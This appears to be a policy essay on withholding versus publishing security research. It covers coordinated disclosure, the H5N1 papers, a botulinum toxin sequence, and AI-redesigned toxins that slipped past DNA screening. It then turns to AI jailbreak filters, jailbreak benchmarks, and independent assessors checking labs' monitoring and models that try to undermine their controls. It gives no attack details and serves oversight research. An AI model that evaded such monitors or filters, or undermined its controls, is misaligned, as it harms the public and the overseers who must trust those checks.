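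Research on open-source software addresses the question more directly. Ransbotham (2010), using similar security alerts, found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source programs sooner and more widely than flaws in closed ones. This suggests that access to source code helps attackers. But the comparison covers only the period after a flaw becomes public, when source code makes it easier to write an exploit. It leaves out the flaws that outsiders found and fixed earlier because they could read the code, which is the main benefit supporters of openness expect.

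### Disclosure with a deadline

For years, researchers who found a flaw disagreed about whether to tell everybody or only the vendor. Telling everybody let attackers learn of the flaw before there was a patch, but if only the vendor knew, the flaw often went unfixed. Park and Park quote a 2004 account according to which companies used to deny that flaws existed and not bother to fix them.

Coordinated disclosure emerged as the compromise. A researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a fixed period to fix it, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination center in the United States, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the patch.

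The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. Arora, Telang and two colleagues found in a 2010 study that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Vendors fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. Those vendors were mostly large companies with the staff to respond, and smaller ones might do worse.

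Coordinated disclosure withholds the details of an attack for a limited time, so it does not support withholding the design of a defense indefinitely. A developer could set a similar time limit, for example by promising to release a filter's code a fixed period after publication, or when a newer filter replaces it.

A case from December 2026 tests the limits of this norm. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect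 NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers.

Anthropic had published a different cryptographic result in full the same week. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the result weakened the mathematical case for two of those new standards but did not provide a practical attack. The company published results on HAWK and the new standards, where nobody was in immediate danger, and withheld one about systems that people already rely on and can't replace quickly.

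Outsiders can't check the withheld result, but Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has vouched that the discovery is new and valid. The two companies advised people to move to the new standards, and they plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027. They don't expect the secret to last forever, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two labs found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that RAND's old estimate of the rediscovery rate is now too low for flaws of this kind.

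### When there is no complete patch

A disclosure deadline works best when the vendor can remove the flaw. MIFARE cards and TETRA radios were harder to fix because their owners had to replace hardware or add other protections, so the researchers gave more notice. Radboud's group informed NXP and the Dutch government about seven months before its paper appeared, and Midnight Blue waited more than a year and a half. Both still published, because people who relied on the cards and radios could not protect themselves against a weakness they did not know about.

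A jailbreak filter falls between these cases, because blocking one technique may leave similar ones working. A researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish. Setting a fixed publication date avoids this. The researcher can then disclose which defense failed, on what range of requests, and whether the developer's changes helped. The exact prompts could stay private for longer if similar ones still work. Other companies with similar filters also need a warning before publication, because the same jailbreak may work on theirs.

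Replacing a whole defense takes longer than blocking one technique, and cryptographers have started to plan for that. According to Otto, the NSA advised organizations on December 2 to list the encryption they use, deal first with equipment they can't update, and treat the ability to replace a cipher as being as important as its strength. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) also reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A model may likewise be impossible to secure once people have downloaded its weights. A filter on a company's own servers is much easier to replace, if the company has another method ready when the first one fails.

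## The record in biology: withheld sequences and screening methods

People who want to withhold research for security reasons often point to biology, where mistakes are hard to undo. A company can update a filter on its own servers within days, but if a germ or toxin gets past existing vaccines and treatments, new ones may take months or years to develop, test and distribute. Information that helps an attacker can therefore stay dangerous long after publication.

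However, besides information, a biological attacker needs laboratory materials, equipment and practical skill that a paper can't supply. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint". Almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it, and only a few companies make complex genes. Many DNA companies check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them.

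Jailbreaks differ from the biological cases in two ways. Developers can often block a known jailbreak quickly, but anyone who has it can use it without a laboratory.

AI may also lower the skill barrier. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of this in a June 2026 open letter that asked lawmakers to require screening of DNA orders. If they are right, more people will be able to use what scientists publish. But AI models may also be able to fill in what scientists leave out, which would make withholding less effective.

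### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, and 340 of them (59 percent) were fatal. The virus did not spread easily between people, but scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. In 2011, two groups with US government funding reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

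Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. In December 2011, it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, withholding publicly funded results at such a late stage was unprecedented.

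The board's main reason was that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits, such as better vaccines or closer monitoring of wild birds. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that a secondary concern was accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. Under the board's plan, authorized researchers with a legitimate need would still receive the withheld details.

Scientists disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought the reported fatality rate was too high because the official count missed people without symptoms. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that surveys of exposed people were consistent with a rate between 30 and 80 percent.

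At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

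The board had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but it also had a practical reason for the change. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from flu researchers and health officials as well as from attackers.

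The first paper appeared about five months after the board's original recommendation. Nobody can say whether this delayed an attacker, because there is no public evidence that one was waiting. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier had announced the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so anyone interested could already have known that such a virus was possible. Redaction would have hidden the method but not the idea, much as leaving the code out of a defense paper does.

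### The "type H" botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxins cause botulism, a rare form of paralysis that doctors treat with antitoxins. Scientists sort the toxins into types, traditionally by testing which antitoxin neutralizes each one. By 2013 they had recognized seven types, A to G, the last of them about four decades earlier.

That October, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin. They had found it in a case of infant botulism, and none of the standard antitoxins neutralized it in their tests. They named it type H but withheld its gene sequence, which the journal would normally have expected them to deposit in a public database. They planned to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed.

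Other laboratories could not check the claim from the paper alone. They needed the sequence to compare the toxin with known types and find out whether it was new, and they needed the toxin itself, or the bacterium that produced it, to test whether existing treatments worked. The sequence resembles a defense's code and the toxin resembles the running system, in that each allows a different kind of test.

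Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration made a draft genome of the bacterium public in late 2014, about 14 months after the original report. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) obtained the bacterium and reported in 2015 that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that antitoxins worked much less efficiently on the hybrid than on the reference toxins.

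The toxin's name changed along with the claim. In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016), Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, including researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called it FA to reflect its hybrid structure. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) argued for HA instead, based on how antibodies recognized the toxin. The disagreement over names lasted long after the sequence was public, so secrecy can't explain all of it.

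The sequence was withheld because no treatment was thought to exist. Outside tests showed that one did, but they might have come sooner if outsiders had had the material. In the meantime, anyone who relied on the 2013 report could have concluded that the available antitoxins did not work against this toxin.

If the researchers had published their sequence in 2013, the comparison of sequences could have begun almost immediately, so withholding it probably accounts for most of the 14 months. The antitoxin tests, however, required experiments on a dangerous bacterium in a laboratory authorized to handle it, which would have taken months even if the sequence had been public.

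The California researchers still had a reasonable case for caution. If the toxin had resisted every treatment, they could not have taken back a published sequence. They could have reduced the harm from being wrong by giving the sequence and the bacterium to a second qualified laboratory before publication and reporting both laboratories' results together.

### The Paraphrase Project

The closest biological parallel to a withheld AI defense is the Paraphrase Project, a study of the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. Like a guard classifier, this software has to detect dangerous requests without blocking too many harmless ones.

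The project began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. They used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer, and most of the resulting sequences passed the screening. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council, who had a copy of the findings at the workshop, advised against distributing them.

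Microsoft then worked confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity organizations for ten months to test and improve the software. The updated versions caught almost all the redesigned sequences that seemed likely to work. Nobody made any of the proteins during this study, so it could not show how many would have been harmful.

The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security and kept the weakness confidential until the fix was ready. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account of the project, says that protective measures were "in place and widely adopted" before the public learned of the problem. An early version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, came out in 2024, and *Science* published the final version on October 2, 2025. The fix did not protect against companies that do no screening.

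*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had been trying to prevent attackers from reproducing it. Some of the experts the team consulted urged full transparency, while others urged restraint.

The solution was to publish the general method, overall results and a public supplement, and to place the sensitive data and code under controlled access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, manages the material and divides it into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers applying for access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

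The team also planned for the arrangement to last. Microsoft funded it with an endowment to IBBIS, and the rules allow material to be declassified when the risk falls and transferred to another organization if IBBIS closes. The H5N1 board had needed this kind of system in 2012 but could not find anyone to run it.

| | Paraphrase Project | Anthropic's 2025 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Published | General method, overall results, a supplement | General method, example rules, prompt templates, test results |
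| Held back | Sensitive data and code | Training code, training data, weights, some details |
| Access for outsiders | Any researcher may apply | Invited testers could use a prototype, and the public could use a one-week demo |
| Who decides | IBBIS's expert committee | Anthropic |
| Fix in use before publication | Yes, according to Microsoft | Not a comparable case, since the paper presented a new defense and not a flaw in an existing one |

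The comparison is limited because much of what the Paraphrase team held back would help someone repeat the attack, which makes it more like a collection of working jailbreaks than the training code of a filter. Screening software is often more open. IBBIS distributes a free, open-source screening program, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. SecureDNA, another free system, keeps both customers' orders and its list of dangerous sequences encrypted, even while comparing them. Its developers described how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Biologists have therefore found ways to publish a defense and restrict only the material most useful to an attacker.

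### How the restricted material has been used

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have asked IBBIS for the Paraphrase material, how many requests the committee has approved, or how long a decision takes. Without them, we cannot tell whether the arrangement gives outside researchers a practical way to check the work.

The clearest public use so far is by the original team. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) put the updated software through a harder test, using 5,505 sequences from the earlier project and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

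The team scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of error:

- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences the tool classified correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flagged, and FN is the number of dangerous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. In one of the harder settings, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8.

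The paper identifies the tools only by number, so a DNA company can't tell from it which one scored 0.5. Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range is a risk for companies choosing a tool. They again placed the detailed data, including the result for each sequence, with IBBIS.

The test was not independent. Twelve of the thirteen authors had worked on the 2025 paper, and several work for companies that develop screening software or sell DNA. One works for IBBIS, which decides who else may see the data. The group had the expertise and access to find and fix the problem quickly, but a test by people with no stake in the software would be more convincing.

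Researchers at NIST have provided a partly independent check, in a study that also included Horvitz and Wittmann from the first project. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, used harmless proteins to study in the laboratory what the first project had studied only on computers. The results suggested that current AI design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and evade the updated screening. The study also shows that researchers can test an important part of a security claim without dangerous material.

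### What withholding delayed

| Case | What outsiders lacked | For how long | What later work found |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | The full papers | About five months after the board's first recommendation | The board judged the research less dangerous |
| "Type H" toxin | The gene sequence | About 14 months | The toxin was a hybrid, and an existing antitoxin worked |
| Paraphrase Project | Sensitive data and code | Still restricted | The updated software held up fairly well, and the danger may be smaller than it first appeared |

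In all three cases, the danger looked smaller after more study. This may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that people have to decide whether to withhold a result soon after discovering it, when they know least about it. They will pay more attention to the results that look most alarming, and some of those will turn out to be less serious. This pattern is a reason to set a date for reconsidering the decision. Caution can still be rational, since publishing one catastrophic result could do more harm than withholding many harmless ones.

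None of the cases measures attacker delay. An attacker who gave up for lack of a sequence would leave no public trace, and neither would one who never needed it. The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence that withholding works, because biological attacks are rare whether or not scientists publish. In the Paraphrase case, the updated software probably protects people more than the secrecy does. The team used open-source design tools, so skilled people might be able to repeat the work without the restricted files, but they would then face better screening.

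The toxin case is a single example, but it is much better evidence of a delay in verification, because the original claim, the release of the genome and the correction are all dated.

Secrecy about which DNA companies screen their orders has a more predictable effect. IFP's strategy aims for at least 80 percent of companies to screen while attackers remain unsure which ones do. Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call this "strategic ambiguity". If 80 percent screened, an attacker who chose a company at random would have a four in five chance of picking one that did. An attacker with a public list could avoid those companies. Regulators could still inspect every company in private while the list stayed hidden. Hiding the details of a jailbreak filter helps less, because attackers can probe the filter directly.

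### Rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The H5N1 board saw the research only after the scientists had finished it, when withholding the papers was almost the only option left. US rules now focus on the earlier decision to fund the work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, put the order into effect and replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls, or might fall, into this category. An independent body reviews the uncertain cases.

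The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider a special review for potentially dangerous papers but doesn't require one. It counts "an information hazard" among the harms research can cause, but it prohibits purely computational work only if a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. A study like the first stage of the Paraphrase Project would therefore probably fall outside the ban. The White House plans to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

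Scientists had mixed reactions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell what the government would fund. In September, two biosafety specialists were asking other researchers to help draft proposed guidance, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter.

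The latest US policy on screening DNA orders also has a gap, because it applies only to federally funded science. Congress would have to extend it to other customers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell to the US market.

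Other proposals would restrict the data that biological AI models learn from. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to treat certain infectious disease data much like sensitive health records. The plan would have to cover the data before publication, because nobody can recall it afterwards. NTI's Jaime Yassif considers it an open question whether data controls should cover only human pathogens or a much wider range. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes managing access to the models themselves, with stricter conditions for riskier tools.

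Withholding a wider range of information would affect more honest researchers, and some biologists are wary of the whole approach. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), David Baker and George Church wanted companies to screen and record all DNA orders, but argued that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage scientists from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods". Baker had helped with the 2023 exercise that led to the Paraphrase Project. Their proposal would restrict access to physical material when someone orders it, while leaving the methods open for other scientists to check.

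## Sharing code with chosen outsiders

Biologists in the Paraphrase Project published their method and let a committee decide who could see the sensitive files. AI developers can also release only parts of a defense, release all of it later, or show it to selected people.

| Option | What an attacker gains | What a researcher can check | How long it takes | Who can block the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
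| Delayed release | Everything, but later | The original defense | Weeks to years | The developer, until the release |
| Code without weights, data or thresholds | Instructions for training a similar filter | The method, and errors in the code | As long as a training run | Nobody |
| Open stand-in trained by the same method | A related model to practice on | The method, with white-box access | As long as it takes to train a second model | Nobody |
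| Bug bounty | Little beyond ordinary use of the product | Whether the live product fails | Days to months | The company, if it pays only for silence |
| Review by a conference committee | Nothing, unless a reviewer leaks the code | Whether the authors' tests give the published numbers | Weeks | The authors, by withdrawing the code |
| Named assessors | Nothing, unless an assessor leaks the material | The real system and the procedures around it | Weeks to months | The company, through access and redactions |

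### Releasing part of a defense

The test program, without the attack prompts, is a sensible part to release first. It shows what text the guard classifier received and how the developers counted a success. An error in such a program made SABRE, the image-classifier defense, look far stronger than it was. An attacker learns little from the test program because it doesn't describe the filter.

Training code is more useful to an attacker, though much less useful than the weights. If a researcher uses it to build a copy of the defense and the copy fails, the company can still attribute the failure to different training data, but it has fewer other differences to cite.

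Anthropic could remove more of the doubt by training an open stand-in for its filter. It would run its own code on an open model, publish the resulting weights, and report how the stand-in and the real filter scored on the same tests. Anthropic could then measure how closely the stand-in resembles its filter, which nobody outside the company can do for HaloGuard's classifiers. Starting from another company's model would make attacks on the stand-in less likely to work on the real filter, but it would also make the two less alike.

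### Releasing it later

Even if a developer repairs nothing during a delay, secrecy may be worth more now than later, because its value falls as attackers rebuild the defense for themselves. Suppose that half of the attackers who could use the code have managed without it after a time h, half of the rest after another h, and so on. Let R be the harm that all these attackers could do in a week, divided by the harm from a week of trusting an unchecked defense. Withholding the code at time t is still worthwhile if R × 0.5^(t/h) is greater than 1, so:

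- longest useful delay = h × log₂ R

If R is 10, the longest useful delay is about 3.3h. If R is 40, it is about 5.3h. Making the attacks four times as harmful adds only 2h, so the delay depends heavily on how quickly attackers can rebuild the defense. If R is 1 or less, the developer should release the code immediately.

Developers can't measure h or R precisely, but announcing a release date is still useful because a delay without one can easily become permanent. They can also tie the release to an event, such as the filter's replacement. Anthropic published a successor to its 2025 filter within a year, so releasing the older training code should now be less risky, although the successor may still use some of it. For anyone to test the original claim, the company would also need to have kept the old weights and settings.

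### Committees and bounties

Many computer security conferences have volunteer committees that check code and award badges to papers whose code works. Under ACM rules, authors can earn some of these badges without publishing their code, as long as the reviewers have access to it. A company could therefore let a committee run its filter in private.

But reviewers usually have only a few weeks and follow the authors' instructions. They learn whether the code reproduces the published numbers, but not whether the test was sound. A committee that ran SABRE's faulty test program might have confirmed the inflated result.

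Bug bounties pay people to report flaws. Testers attack the real product in any way the rules allow, but they usually report only successes, so a bounty can prove that a filter fails but not how often. Anthropic's 2025 demo was more informative because the company counted participants and hours. In 2026 OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems. IT Brief New Zealand explains that traditional bounties cover software flaws such as data exposure, but AI products can also fail through the model's behavior, as in prompt injection.

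The terms of a bounty matter as much as the prize. In its policy on software vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks people not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. Asking for silence is reasonable for a few weeks, but without a deadline like Project Zero's 90 days, any company with such a rule could keep a finding private by never finishing the fix.

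### The MLCommons rules

MLCommons, the industry consortium, had to decide how much of its own test to reveal when it published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The main measure is:

- resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

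The average share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* divides the material as follows.

| Material | Public | For authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact prompts, templates and code |
| Grading | Scoring rules and measured error rates | The grader's models, prompts and thresholds |
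| Results | Each model's overall gap, and averages by type of harm or attack | Every prompt, answer and human label |

An attacker therefore can't look up which model is weakest on questions about weapons. The consortium had other reasons for these limits. If it published the prompts, developers could train on them and score well without making their models any safer. That would be a good reason to withhold a test even if there were no attackers, but it doesn't apply to the code of a defense. MLCommons also left out each model's results by type of harm because it could not yet give reliable margins of error. It had only 24 requests for each type, and its automated grader made too many mistakes.

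The model developers could have declined publication only if a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

Some of the results are hard to interpret without the restricted material. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the grader may have scored the answers wrongly. A researcher who could read the prompts and answers could probably tell which. The only outside review MLCommons has reported so far was by a member organization, which examined the attack code. A review from outside the consortium would be more convincing.

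### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gradually gained more freedom to publish. In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, it had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. But in June 2026, it still needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Сизов (2026) reports the publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer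 data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may publicly criticize a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The architecture category could matter for jailbreak filters. Anthropic's newest published filter reads Claude's internal activations, so an explanation of why it failed might reveal something about Claude's design.

The first large assessment shows how redaction can work, although it examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not a defense against misuse. METR's staff began in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it announced later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main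 conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR could also disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

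Readers who learn of such a disagreement may still be unable to judge who is right. In late November, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White's reason was that the information could help other AI developers, and he did not cite a risk of misuse.

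METR has also examined a defense. It gave Anthropic a 26-page report on weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents before publishing more detail in May (METR, 2026). METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and even within METR, only the researchers directly involved can see the most sensitive material about unreleased models (METR, 2026). This reduces leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work.

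### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors' access can include source code, model checkpoints and training data. A company can therefore show an assessor code that it keeps from the public.

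Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and will assess whether OpenAI would notice such attempts. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.

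None of these projects is mainly about jailbreak filters. The closest is a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, for which METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

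The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves individual staff members, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

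Transluce says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

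### How much a few assessors can settle

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), it takes no money from those companies or their employees. Even without financial dependence, though, an assessor whose work requires access has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it.

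The shortage of people is easier to estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. At that rate, a team of six working every week of the year could complete about eleven assessments. Assessing a jailbreak filter might take less time, but one company may change its filters several times a year, and many other developers would get no assessment.

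Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have not settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so assessors have to rely on judgment, and other people cannot develop standards from judgments they cannot examine. Jailbreak filters are easier to test, because a tester can count how many harmful requests get through. But two assessors may use different attacks or definitions of success, and if neither can publish these, readers won't know why their numbers differ. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

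The best reply is that assessors can see things that released code would not show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning. For example, an assessor with access to the running system could have found the deployment error in Anthropic's 2025 filter. Assessors can also check whether the filter in use is the one the paper describes.

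For these reasons, assessors are a poor substitute for released code in testing whether a method works in general, but they are better placed to test whether one company's product works. A company could make the assessors' results easier to check by keeping a copy of the tested filter and giving a second organization the same access, so that it could repeat the work without anyone publishing the filter.

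Each additional holder of the material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems for a way in. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If ten organizations held a filter's weights and each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having assessors work on company devices.

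### Researchers who were not invited

Most researchers will never receive an invitation. They can still test a public product, but if its terms of service forbid this, they risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise two protections to people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly: a legal safe harbor against lawsuits by the company, and a technical safe harbor against account suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

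Researchers need a company to promise not to ban them as well as not to sue them, because a serious test of a filter requires sending many harmful requests, which could otherwise get them banned. An account that nobody can ban would also be useful to criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that the company would not choose its own critics. The company could still monitor the approved accounts.

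American law gives these researchers only partial protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to give a harmful answer counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testing from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from copyright law.

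A safe harbor reveals none of the code, so it helps attackers little if the vetting works. It also lets researchers publish without the company's approval, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's assessors can fully do. But researchers under a safe harbor still have only black-box access.

### A release plan for two filters

Suppose first that a company protects its chatbot with a prompt-based filter. The company gives an open model some written rules and a few examples, and uses it to judge each request. The defense consists of the prompts, a short program and a threshold, so anyone who has them can run an exact copy.

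A coding agent can build a similar filter in about a day, which weakens the case for secrecy. If half of the capable attackers would have a good enough copy within a week, and R is 10, the longest useful delay is about three weeks. The company could spend those weeks paying testers to attack the filter and fixing what they find, then publish everything except the current threshold and a few of the examples, which it can change regularly. Researchers could run the filter immediately, with no training and at little cost. If someone broke it, the company could rewrite the prompts quickly.

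Now suppose the company has trained a classifier from its own private model, using attacks collected during months of paid testing. Publishing the weights would give attackers something they could not easily build. If it took six months for half of them to obtain a good substitute, the same formula would give a delay of about 20 months, by which time the company might have replaced the classifier. The first independent test should happen sooner than that.

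The company can avoid this by treating each part separately. The test program, written rules and training code help attackers much less than the weights do, so their R is lower and may be close to 1. The company could publish these with the paper, along with an open stand-in trained from another developer's model. It would keep the weights, thresholds and collected attacks private, but let two independent assessors test the live filter and publish its failure rates. A safe harbor would let other researchers test the product too. When the company retires the classifier, it could release the thresholds and most of the data. If it trained the next filter from the same model, it should keep the old weights private for longer, since attacks on the old filter may also work on the new one.
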